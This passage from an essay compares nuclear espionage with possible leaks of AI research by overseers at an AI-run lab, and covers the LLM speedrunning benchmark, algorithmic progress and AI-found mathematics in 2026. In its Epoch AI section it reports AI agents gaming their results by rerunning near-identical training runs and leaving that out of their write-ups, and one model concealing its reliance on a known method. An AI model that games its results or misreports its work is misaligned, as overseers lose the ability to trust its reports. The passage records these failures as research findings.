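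Fuchs's knowledge of the hydrogen bomb was less useful. He left Los Alamos in 1946, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not propose the design behind modern hydrogen bombs until 1951. Fuchs understood the laboratory's earlier ideas well, but they were not the ones that worked. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, dismissed the common claim that Fuchs gave away useful hydrogen bomb secrets as "nonsense" in an interview quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Staff of an AI-run lab could likewise leak ideas that have been replaced, if its agents change their approach between the briefing and the leak.

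The American government also revealed a lot on purpose. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project that left out the more advanced bomb design. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, thought the most technical secrets were the ones worth protecting. His critics thought even a general outline would save rivals time. Gordin considers the critics more right than wrong, since Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. If Gordin is right, an overseer who knew only the outline of a lab's research could still leak something valuable.

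### The Urenco drawings

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company. British, Dutch and German partners had founded Urenco in 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Its gas centrifuges spun uranium gas very fast to separate out the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. Khan had not designed the centrifuges, but he had access to the documents and took drawings back to Pakistan.

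Pakistan built centrifuges from them and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later supplied related designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, with very different results. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a large centrifuge hall in 2010. Iran obtained its first drawings in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a working chain of centrifuges until 2006. Libya tried to buy an entire plant but did not have one running when it gave up its program in 2003. It then sent the equipment to the United States.

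So the drawings alone cannot explain the results. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that access to stolen or imported technology was ever the main constraint. He argues that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-era centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to MIT News, he also found that today's export controls would not have stopped earlier programs.

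If Kemp is right, a country with capable engineers could have managed without Khan's drawings, though the drawings probably helped it avoid some mistakes. A country without such engineers could fail even with them. Libya's experience is consistent with this, but Libya also stopped for political reasons, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with another ten years.

Kemp's argument applies to a basic machine. By 2004, Urenco's best centrifuges did close to a hundred times the work of its earliest ones, so anyone copying drawings from the 1970s was far behind the company. The gap mattered little to a state that wanted a few bombs, because it could make up for poor machines by building more of them. It would matter more to an AI company that needed its model to compete with the leader's.

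Pakistan also received something closer to complete instructions. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested. According to the chapter on nuclear weapons in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Pakistan still needed several years to master the design.

To get around the problem, Iraq bought specialized furnaces, presses and cameras from Western companies, collected the open literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons. By the 1991 Gulf War, after about fifteen years, it had neither enough enriched uranium nor a finished design. Part of the delay was due to an Israeli air raid that disabled its reactor in 1981. The program's other main weakness was a lack of skilled people.

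Holloway argues that Soviet scientists could make good use of the intelligence because they were already so advanced. They could recognize what was missing from a spy's report, ask for it, and work it out themselves if nobody could supply it. The recipient's knowledge seems to have mattered at least as much as the carrier's, and a carrier with little understanding helped most where the recipient had experts who could spot the gaps. This lesson is limited because it comes from a handful of countries that also differed in money, urgency and politics.

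### Whether drawings are enough

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, another sociologist, used many of these cases to argue in 1995 that people could uninvent nuclear weapons. If designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, and nobody designs one for two generations, that knowledge is lost when the last designers die. A later generation would have the physics textbooks and perhaps the drawings, but would have to repeat something like the original invention.

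They began with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists badly underestimated how much work would remain once the theory was clear. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom were solving engineering problems no one had expected.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Several designers called their work an art. A new designer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

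The British bomb is the most informative of their cases because Britain had experienced scientists as well as documents. More than twenty scientists from its wartime team had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, so after the war they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the Americans' work. Fuchs helped the most. His memory of Los Alamos was outstanding because he had been reporting on it to the Soviets, and he had also taken papers with him.

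The British still needed five years, and by 1952 more than a thousand people were working on the weapon. The former Los Alamos scientists could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but they had not worked on everything and knew only roughly how to make some parts. They also changed the design, because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb. An overseer would probably know even less about making the parts.

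MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves raise most of the serious objections to the argument. Every foreign program they examined seems to have succeeded at its first test, which is hard to explain if the essential skills exist only inside existing laboratories. The copies took longer than the original, but this is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems, because nearly all of these programs also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, a huge industrial task. Nobody can say how long a team that already had the material would have needed to design a bomb.

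Some of the missing knowledge may have been things that metallurgists and engineers could have written down for the physicists, rather than tacit knowledge. The interviews are also open to doubt, since designers who feared a ban on nuclear testing had a reason to say that only testing could maintain their judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to trust their programs more.

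The designers had also spent their careers on sophisticated weapons that leave little room for error. Simpler designs tolerate more error, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people who took short cuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly. Kemp's history of the centrifuge also weakens their argument, at least for enrichment, because it suggests that many countries can develop the practical skills by themselves.

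The evidence therefore better supports a delay of some years than a lasting barrier. In AI, such a delay can still be decisive if Kokotajlo is right about how fast stolen ideas go out of date.

### What the spies' record suggests about AI

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the value of spying on AI research depends on what gives the leader its advantage over rivals. If that advantage is a simple, abstract idea, like the basic principle of a bomb, a spy can easily pass it on and the theft matters a great deal. If progress comes mostly from scaling up existing methods, as the scaling hypothesis holds, stealing ideas about algorithms matters less. Spies could still help by passing on what the leader knows about data or assembling enough computing power.

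The essay also describes how theft can undermine controls on materials. The Western allies had cornered the world's high-quality uranium ore, and building a uranium bomb from the ore left to the Soviets would have been slow and expensive. That ore was good enough for producing plutonium, though, and the stolen plutonium bomb design let them take that route. Theft could undermine export controls on AI chips in a similar way. An algorithmic insight that halves the computing needed for training would help a company short of chips as much as doubling its supply, at least for the models it applies to.

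Some knowledge was much harder to steal. The essay's example is research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. It quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says doctoral students acquire taste partly by watching an adviser's face as they pitch an idea. A spy can't put taste learned this way into a report. A rival might instead bring the researcher over, but the Soviets did not fully trust the atomic spies who fled to them and made limited use of them. The essay leaves open how much this protects the leading project, because the best researchers at the second-best project may have nearly as much taste as those at the best one.

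The essay is about human researchers. An overseer in an AI-run lab might have little of this judgment to offer. A leaked list of the projects that had worked and those the lab had dropped would leave a rival with far fewer choices to make now, though it would not help the rival choose well next year.

An overseer would also have help that Greenglass lacked. Greenglass could not supply the formula that the Soviet official wanted, but an overseer could ask one of the lab's own AI agents a rival's question during what looked like an ordinary review. The lab might notice, since it can log every question. But overseers have to ask about things they don't understand, and a lab that discouraged this would weaken its own oversight.

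## GPT-2 training records: how much description a rival's AI needs

The Soviet team that received Klaus Fuchs's documents took four years to turn them into a bomb. A rival AI company could give a leaked description to AI agents, and the leak's value would depend on what those agents could do with it. Researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh measured something close to this in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025). They gave agents descriptions of known improvements to the training of a small language model and recorded how much of each improvement the agents could reproduce.

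### The contest and the 19 tasks

The improvements come from the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest that began in June 2024. Each entrant trains a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. The first script took 45 minutes. By May 2025, entrants had set 21 successive records and cut the time to less than 3 minutes. Some of the gains came from new algorithms, and others from running the same calculations faster on the chips.

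Every record comes with its code and a summary of the changes, so Zhao and colleagues knew exactly what an agent was supposed to reproduce. Each task covers the step from one record to the next. They left out one of the 20 steps, leaving 19 tasks, because its whole speedup came from upgrading PyTorch, the software library the scripts run on.

In every task, the agent starts with the older record's script and tries to match the newer one. It gets either no hint or one or more of these:

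- pseudocode, which sets out the logic of the change in a form between English and code
- a plain-language description of what changed and why it helped
- a short paper that presents the change in the style of a research article

The language model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints from the records' code and change notes, and people checked and corrected them. Even an overseer who didn't understand the code could ask one of the lab's own agents for similar hints.

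An agent can try up to 20 changed scripts in one run. Its score is the fraction of speedup recovered:

(*t*ᵢ − *t*′ᵢ₊₁) / (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₊₁)

Here *t*ᵢ is the old record's training time, *t*ᵢ₊₁ is the new record's, and *t*′ᵢ₊₁ is the agent's. Suppose the old record is 300 seconds, the new one is 240, and the agent takes 270. The human entrants saved 60 seconds and the agent saved 30, so the score is 30/60, or 0.5. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that matches the new record scores 1.

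### What each kind of hint was worth

Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The table gives the average scores with hints. Each range runs from the worst to the best of five ways of organizing the attempts, such as making 20 independent tries or repeatedly improving the best script so far.

| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Short paper | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
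| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0.40–0.43 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.12–0.25 | 0.24–0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.24–0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.13–0.23 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.14–0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.05–0.18 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.06–0.34 | 0.10–0.31 |

The clearest result is for o3-mini, which recovered about twice as much from pseudocode as from a plain-language description. The pseudocode stated what to do, while much of the description was about why the change helped. Greater detail doesn't explain the difference, because the pseudocode was meant to give the main logic without implementation details. Adding the description to the pseudocode made o3-mini's results worse.

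An overseer who had read a report and remembered the gist could probably reproduce something like the plain-language description. Given that description, o3-mini did only slightly better than an agent with no hint. Someone who understood the method well enough to write out its steps would have helped the rival much more. This somewhat supports the idea that a leaker needs to understand the research, but the evidence comes from one model. For Gemini and Claude, the kind of hint made no consistent difference.

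DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and broke the code. A rival with weak agents could waste time on a partial leak in the same way. But R1 improved a lot when it had all three hints, so some recipients may gain more from several accounts of the same change than from one good account.

More information did not always help. One record used FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature released in August 2024, possibly too late for o3-mini and R1 to have learned about it in training. When Zhao and colleagues gave both models an article explaining the feature, with examples, both did slightly worse.

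Later records were also harder to reproduce than early ones, because the remaining gains required more complex changes. A leading lab's current improvements are probably more like the later records. Because the contest is public, the models may have seen some of the answers in training, which would have raised their scores.

### Starting from somebody else's code

The agents in this test began with everything the record holder had except the latest improvement. A rival company usually would not have all that, and would have to fit the leaked idea into its own training code.

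Zhao and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer to this situation. They gave o3-mini all three hints for each record, but made it build on its own script from the previous record instead of the human script. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second (compared with about 60% when it started from the human script), and none of the third.

So even a good description can lose its value when the recipient's code differs from the code it describes. A real rival would have one advantage over o3-mini, because its code works and its engineers know it well. But that code might differ from the leader's in far more ways than o3-mini's script differed from the human one. We can't tell from the experiment which of these matters more. A carrier who also brought the code would remove the problem.

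### What agents could do by 2026

All four models are now well out of date. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), this length rose from about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

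Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models on the 19 tasks, but AI systems have started to set records in the contest itself. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in February 2026, after eight rounds of changes. It was the third AI system to contribute, and its 1.6% speedup was larger than the other two systems' 0.9% and 1.3%. Aster sped up training by refining the low-level code that moves data in and out of the chips' memory and by avoiding repeated calculations.

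This is impressive given that agents were struggling to reproduce old records in 2025. But a recipient of leaked research needs to be able to build an unfamiliar method from a description, which is a different skill from shaving 1.6% off a script.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports a closer test, with 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, an agent has to recreate a missing plot by running the experiments that the source paper describes, and only the judge sees the original plot. The system it introduces, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter model that directs another model with an estimated 5 trillion parameters. Together they do meaningfully better than the larger model alone.

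That suggests that part of the skill of reproducing research is deciding what to try next, and that a fairly small model can learn to do this. A rival could train such a model on published papers long before it received any leak. But published papers are written for outsiders to follow, and a leaked summary might leave out steps that everyone at the lab took for granted. Reproducing a plot may also be easier than speeding up one's own training run.

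### Models that knew the method and still fell short

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), with and without knowing about it. SDPO is a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

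GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Epoch gave each of them 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, and asked for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing method. The agents had to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments, analyze the results and decide when to stop. Epoch then compared their gains over the existing method with SDPO's.

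On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training considerably slower, and part of its score came from reruns that Epoch did not count. Correcting for both lowers the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The write-ups also explained the new mechanisms in detail, even though these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

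An overseer who relied on these write-ups could have given a rival a clear, detailed account of a method that doesn't work. Epoch's researchers found the problem by checking the results and reading the agents' transcripts. A lab would presumably run similar checks before using a method in a product, so an overseer who knew which methods had gone into the lab's latest model would have better information than one who had read every report.

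Before Epoch finished its write-up, two newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both showed signs of having memorized its details, but neither matched the original paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though that change added little to its score.

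Knowing the idea therefore seems to have helped, but much of the difficulty was in carrying it out. It's hard to say how much it helped, because the newer models were also more capable, and Astra might have beaten Sol without having seen the paper. Owen and Bye think memory explains most of Astra's score. The search for "SDPO" makes that plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of greater capability.

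The best comparison for separating them uses the same model twice. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, a far better description than most overseers could supply, and Fable 5 still did not match the paper's results. This is only one method, so it would be rash to conclude much about others.

Harry Collins found that laser builders would give up too early on a difficult result unless they knew it was real. Fable 5.1 failed in a similar way. It apparently remembered a paper reporting that SDPO worked, but dropped SDPO anyway. A rival would have had more reason to keep trying if it had heard from an overseer that the leading lab used SDPO in its best model.

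### A few large ideas or thousands of small ones

How much one idea is worth to a recipient depends on what a lab's lead consists of. RAND's experts judged that some of the most valuable insights were tiny. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure where algorithmic gains had come from.

The researchers started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time. Each component improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and most by less than 1.5. The gains also overlapped. All the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text in order, together improved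 efficiency 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. The explanation was that some improvements help more at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated an advantage of 352 times.

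The other change that mattered more at scale was a correction to how developers split their computing between a larger model and more data. A 2020 rule, Kaplan scaling, favored larger models. In 2022, researchers found that developers should increase model size and data equally, which became known as Chinchilla scaling. This correction gave a gain of about 3.7 times by 2023, and all the other improvements in the calculation gave 2.6 times. Multiplying these two gains by the transformer's gives a total of around 3,400. Because the gains multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms, and on that basis the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the total.

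Both ideas can be stated in a sentence each. An overseer could repeat "Increase the data as fast as the model" after one meeting, without understanding the theory. If a lab's lead consisted of ideas like these, its staff could leak most of them in conversation.

The 88% figure has several limitations. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and many small, untested innovations could account for some of the difference. The study stops in 2023, before labs relied as heavily on reinforcement learning. It also measures only efficiency, so it mostly misses changes that mainly keep a training run stable, which are probably a large part of a lab's practical know-how.

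A more basic problem is that the field's progress includes published discoveries, which give no lab a lead. Every serious AI company already uses the transformer and knows about Chinchilla scaling, because the inventors published both. A lab's lead consists of what it has found since then and kept to itself. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of gradual refinement separated by rare changes of architecture. During one of those periods, a lab's lead would consist mostly of small improvements, unless it had found the next major architecture.

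### Muon, a compact idea among many others

The GPT-2 contest took place in such a period and produced one idea that became well known, a new optimizer called Muon, which entrants introduced in October 2024. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of training text. Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, or by 21%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong.

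Muon treats the adjustment to each layer as a matrix and evens out its strength in different directions. A matrix *M* can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths and *U* and *V* contain the directions. Muon replaces *M* with something close to *UV*ᵀ, so that a few strong directions don't dominate the adjustment. It computes this with a short series of matrix multiplications, called Newton–Schulz iteration, which AI chips perform quickly.

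An engineer could write the Muon optimizer down in a few lines of pseudocode. An overseer who didn't follow the mathematics could still remember "orthogonalize the updates with Newton–Schulz", and a capable agent could probably work out the rest. Zhao and colleagues note that later work showed benefits for models much larger than the one in the contest, and the Chinese company Moonshot used Muon to train its model Kimi K2.

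Yet Muon accounts for less than a tenth of the contest's progress, again comparing logarithms. Training became about 15 times faster between the first record and May 2025, and Muon made it 1.26 times faster. The rest came from the other steps, which each cut the time by about an eighth on average. A leak of Muon alone would have left the recipient far behind the record.

The contest may exaggerate the importance of small changes. It fixes the size of the model, so it can't reward ideas that help mainly at larger scale, and it counts engineering tricks that suit one particular machine. But a leading lab also spends much of its time on engineering, and has far more people and agents looking for small gains.

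### When the recipient has fewer chips

If improvements depend on scale, a rival with less computing power gains less from stealing them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model. Economists often assume that an AI system's capability *C* is the quality of its algorithms *A* multiplied by its training computing *T*:

*C* = *A* × *T*

In that case, doubling *A* doubles capability for everyone. In the extreme alternative, better algorithms help only a developer with enough computing to exploit them:

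*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose leaked algorithms raise a rival's *A* from 100 to 200. If its *T* is only 10, its capability stays at 10 × 10 = 100. If its *T* is 150, its capability rises from 100 × 150 = 15,000 to 150 × 150 = 22,500.

The truth presumably lies between the two formulas. The same paper suggests that past algorithms may have favored large scale because developers kept scaling up and looked for methods that worked well at that scale. A lab could instead look for methods that work well with few chips, which would be more useful to a rival with less computing power. Either way, an insight from a lab with enormous computing power is likely to need that much power to be useful.

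Scale also affects whether a rival can check what it has heard. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important improvement may look modest in small experiments, and that some might even make a small model worse. A rival's agents could run a hundred small tests of a leaked idea and wrongly discard it. The leading lab would know better because it had done the large run, and so would an overseer who had seen the result. For such ideas, learning that the method works at full scale could help a rival more than a description of it.

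### How much a person could carry

Nobody could remember thousands of small changes, so someone relying on memory would have to choose which ones to memorize. Even an engineer who understood them all would forget most, and an overseer who had only approved them in batches would probably remember very few.

Choosing the right changes could still help a lot, because Gundlach and colleagues found that a handful accounted for most of the improvement at small scale, while many contributed little. But a rival that has already made its own training efficient may gain less from a stolen trick, because it may overlap with something the rival already does.

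AI agents may further increase the share of progress that comes from small changes. AI systems contributed speedups of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% to the contest. Agents can find many changes of this size, each too minor for anyone to bother describing in casual conversation. If an AI-run lab's lead came mainly from such changes, an overseer could give away little of it by talking, but nearly all of it by copying the code. The rival's agents could then sort through the changes and adapt the ones that suited its own models and chips.

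## AI-made mathematics in 2026: what experts grasped of proofs they did not find

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades, and people then had to work out why the solutions were correct. Overseers in an AI-run lab would be in much the same position if their agents found a new training method. Mathematicians publish their explanations and usually admit what they can't explain, so their experience is some of the best public evidence on how well people can understand research they didn't do.

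### A counterexample short enough to copy

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighboring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map can always be reversed, which would mean that no two points, however far apart, are sent to the same place.

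The counterexample sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a new point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions can check those three points in a few minutes, and algebra software can check the determinant. Hammersley notes in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that Alpöge's posts linked to such a check. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof and has the same date as the announcement.

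A carrier could therefore have copied the whole discovery onto a slip of paper without knowing what a polynomial is. Memorizing it would have been riskier, because one wrong coefficient would probably have made the copy useless.

The day after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. Others had already explained the example in geometric terms, and Tao rewrote the explanation to use less specialized mathematics. It goes roughly like this:

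1. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial. So three different pairs give the same cubic, and the multiplication cannot be reversible.
2. Suppose the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common. Changing the pair slightly then moves the roots only slightly, so it is still clear which root belongs to the linear polynomial. This means that neighboring pairs give different cubics.
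3. With a suitable scaling, these pairs form a four-dimensional space, which has the wrong shape for a counterexample. Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and one of them turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. Rewriting the multiplication in ordinary coordinates gives the counterexample.

A day after the announcement, Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, understood nearly all of the result. He had some help from a chatbot, which he used to discuss the problem and check calculations. He could prove the last step by calculation, but did not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works.

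The explanation is also easier to remember than the formula. Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the example, because a typical map of this size would have to satisfy about 1,300 equations with far fewer adjustable coefficients. But a specialist who heard "look at the ways of factoring a cubic" would have had a good place to start.

*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the formula but calls the coefficients an open problem, although Tao's construction produces them.

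### What two experts did with an AI's algorithm

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. For decades, nobody had lowered either exponent. Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could, and used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

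*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The algorithm came from Claude. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input.

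Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement in September 2026. Their paper came out in early October, so they had at most about five weeks to understand it.

The algorithm multiplies two long, thin matrices, one with *N* rows and *D* columns and the other with *D* rows and *N* columns, when only some of the *N*² entries in their product are needed. Existing fast methods break the multiplication into a tree of smaller ones and compute every entry, which takes at least *N*² steps. The new algorithm skips any branch that contributes only to unwanted entries. If *D* is small enough and *N*²/√*D* entries are wanted, it takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps.

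Skipping branches works for an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, because of how the wanted entries share branches. It doesn't work well for most other identities that generate such trees.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches with the Coppersmith–Winograd identities and others, without success. A leak that said only "try Schönhage's identity" might have been very valuable to them. They might still have failed to find the rest of the argument, and the leak would have been useless to almost anyone else. But a few words can help a lot when the recipient is already close to a proof.

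The two experts could soon do much more than repeat the AI's proof. They replaced one of its steps with known results that made the connections to other problems clearer. They also developed a version that answers questions about single entries, and used it to disprove three more conjectures. They left out some algorithms with slightly better exponents because those were much more complicated. Simplifying an argument requires knowing which parts matter, and a leaker relying on memory would need to know that too.

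They said they could not extend the result to finding four or more numbers that add up to zero. Later that month, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (2026) described a simpler algorithm and extended the improvement to any odd count of numbers. It also reports that some researchers felt people could eventually have discovered the original solution themselves.

This is strong evidence that people can fully understand an important result that AI found alone. But Vassilevska Williams had helped build the theory that connects these problems, and both experts had worked on fast matrix multiplication for years. They also spent weeks on a single result, with Claude's help. Few overseers would have that much expertise or time.

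The 3SUM case also suggests that trying to understand a discovery can make it harder to keep secret. Anthropic told two people outside the company about the algorithm so that they could explain it. They kept the secret until publication, but a lab that brings in experts to explain its agents' discoveries also gives more people the knowledge needed to leak them.

### Proofs that people have not caught up with

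Other results took people longer to understand. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used several AI models to study whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. By August 22, 2026, they had a proof that a computer had checked line by line. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated version "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. When they published more than two weeks later, which was earlier than planned, he still described one of the three papers as AI slop and apologized for it.

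By November 20, the two of them and Matei Coiculescu had a human-readable proof of a stronger result. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked new results by how well people had digested them, with this one first and the Riemann result last.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results at once. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them anyone has understood. If two experts needed a month to understand each one, 300 results would take 50 person-years. Most are probably much easier than 3SUM, but agents can clearly produce results faster than specialists can study them. The published explanations overstate how well people are keeping up, because mathematicians rarely write papers about proofs they couldn't follow.

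STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, warns in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools have made it much easier for authors to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or the field. The 99-member program committee feared that such authors would be unable to answer basic questions about their work at the 2027 conference, so it limited each author to five submissions and required a video with each one.

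STOC's *Author Video Instructions* calls for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the key ideas and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the talk, but one of them must give it on screen. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The public list on STOC's website had 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. This shows that people are writing more papers, but not how many authors understand theirs. The committee's fear is a prediction, and the committee will not announce its decisions until February 2027, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*. The videos will stay private, so outsiders may never learn how many authors failed.

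An AI company could give its overseers the same test, though those who passed would also be better at leaking.

### Why a proof is easier to trust than a training method

The mathematicians had one big advantage over an overseer because they could know the result was correct before they understood it. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what they think it means, but after that, they know that the argument they are trying to understand is correct.

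A training method has no such guarantee. It may help one model but not another, or only at large scale. The agents in Epoch AI's test, for instance, wrote detailed explanations of methods that did little. An overseer could spend a week understanding such a method and learn nothing of value to a rival.

But many training methods, such as the optimizer Muon, are much simpler than these proofs, so overseers may find it easier to understand a method than to judge whether it works.

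### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The closest case in mathematics to a leak by hearsay occurred in September 2026, when two groups published closely related results within a day of each other. One group suspected that hearing about its work had helped the other, and the groups still disagree about what happened.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that blowup can't happen, and proving C or D would show that it can happen in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force.

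Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, worked without the computer calculations that most researchers in this area relied on. They built flows out of infinitely many layers, each a finer ripple that the coarser flow amplifies. By 2023, they had used this method to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which leave out friction. However, the outside force they needed was not smooth, so the method did not yet solve the prize problem.

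Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make the force smooth. They succeeded for the Euler equations in August and announced the result late on September 7. About 12 hours later, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved blowup with a smooth force for the Navier–Stokes equations.

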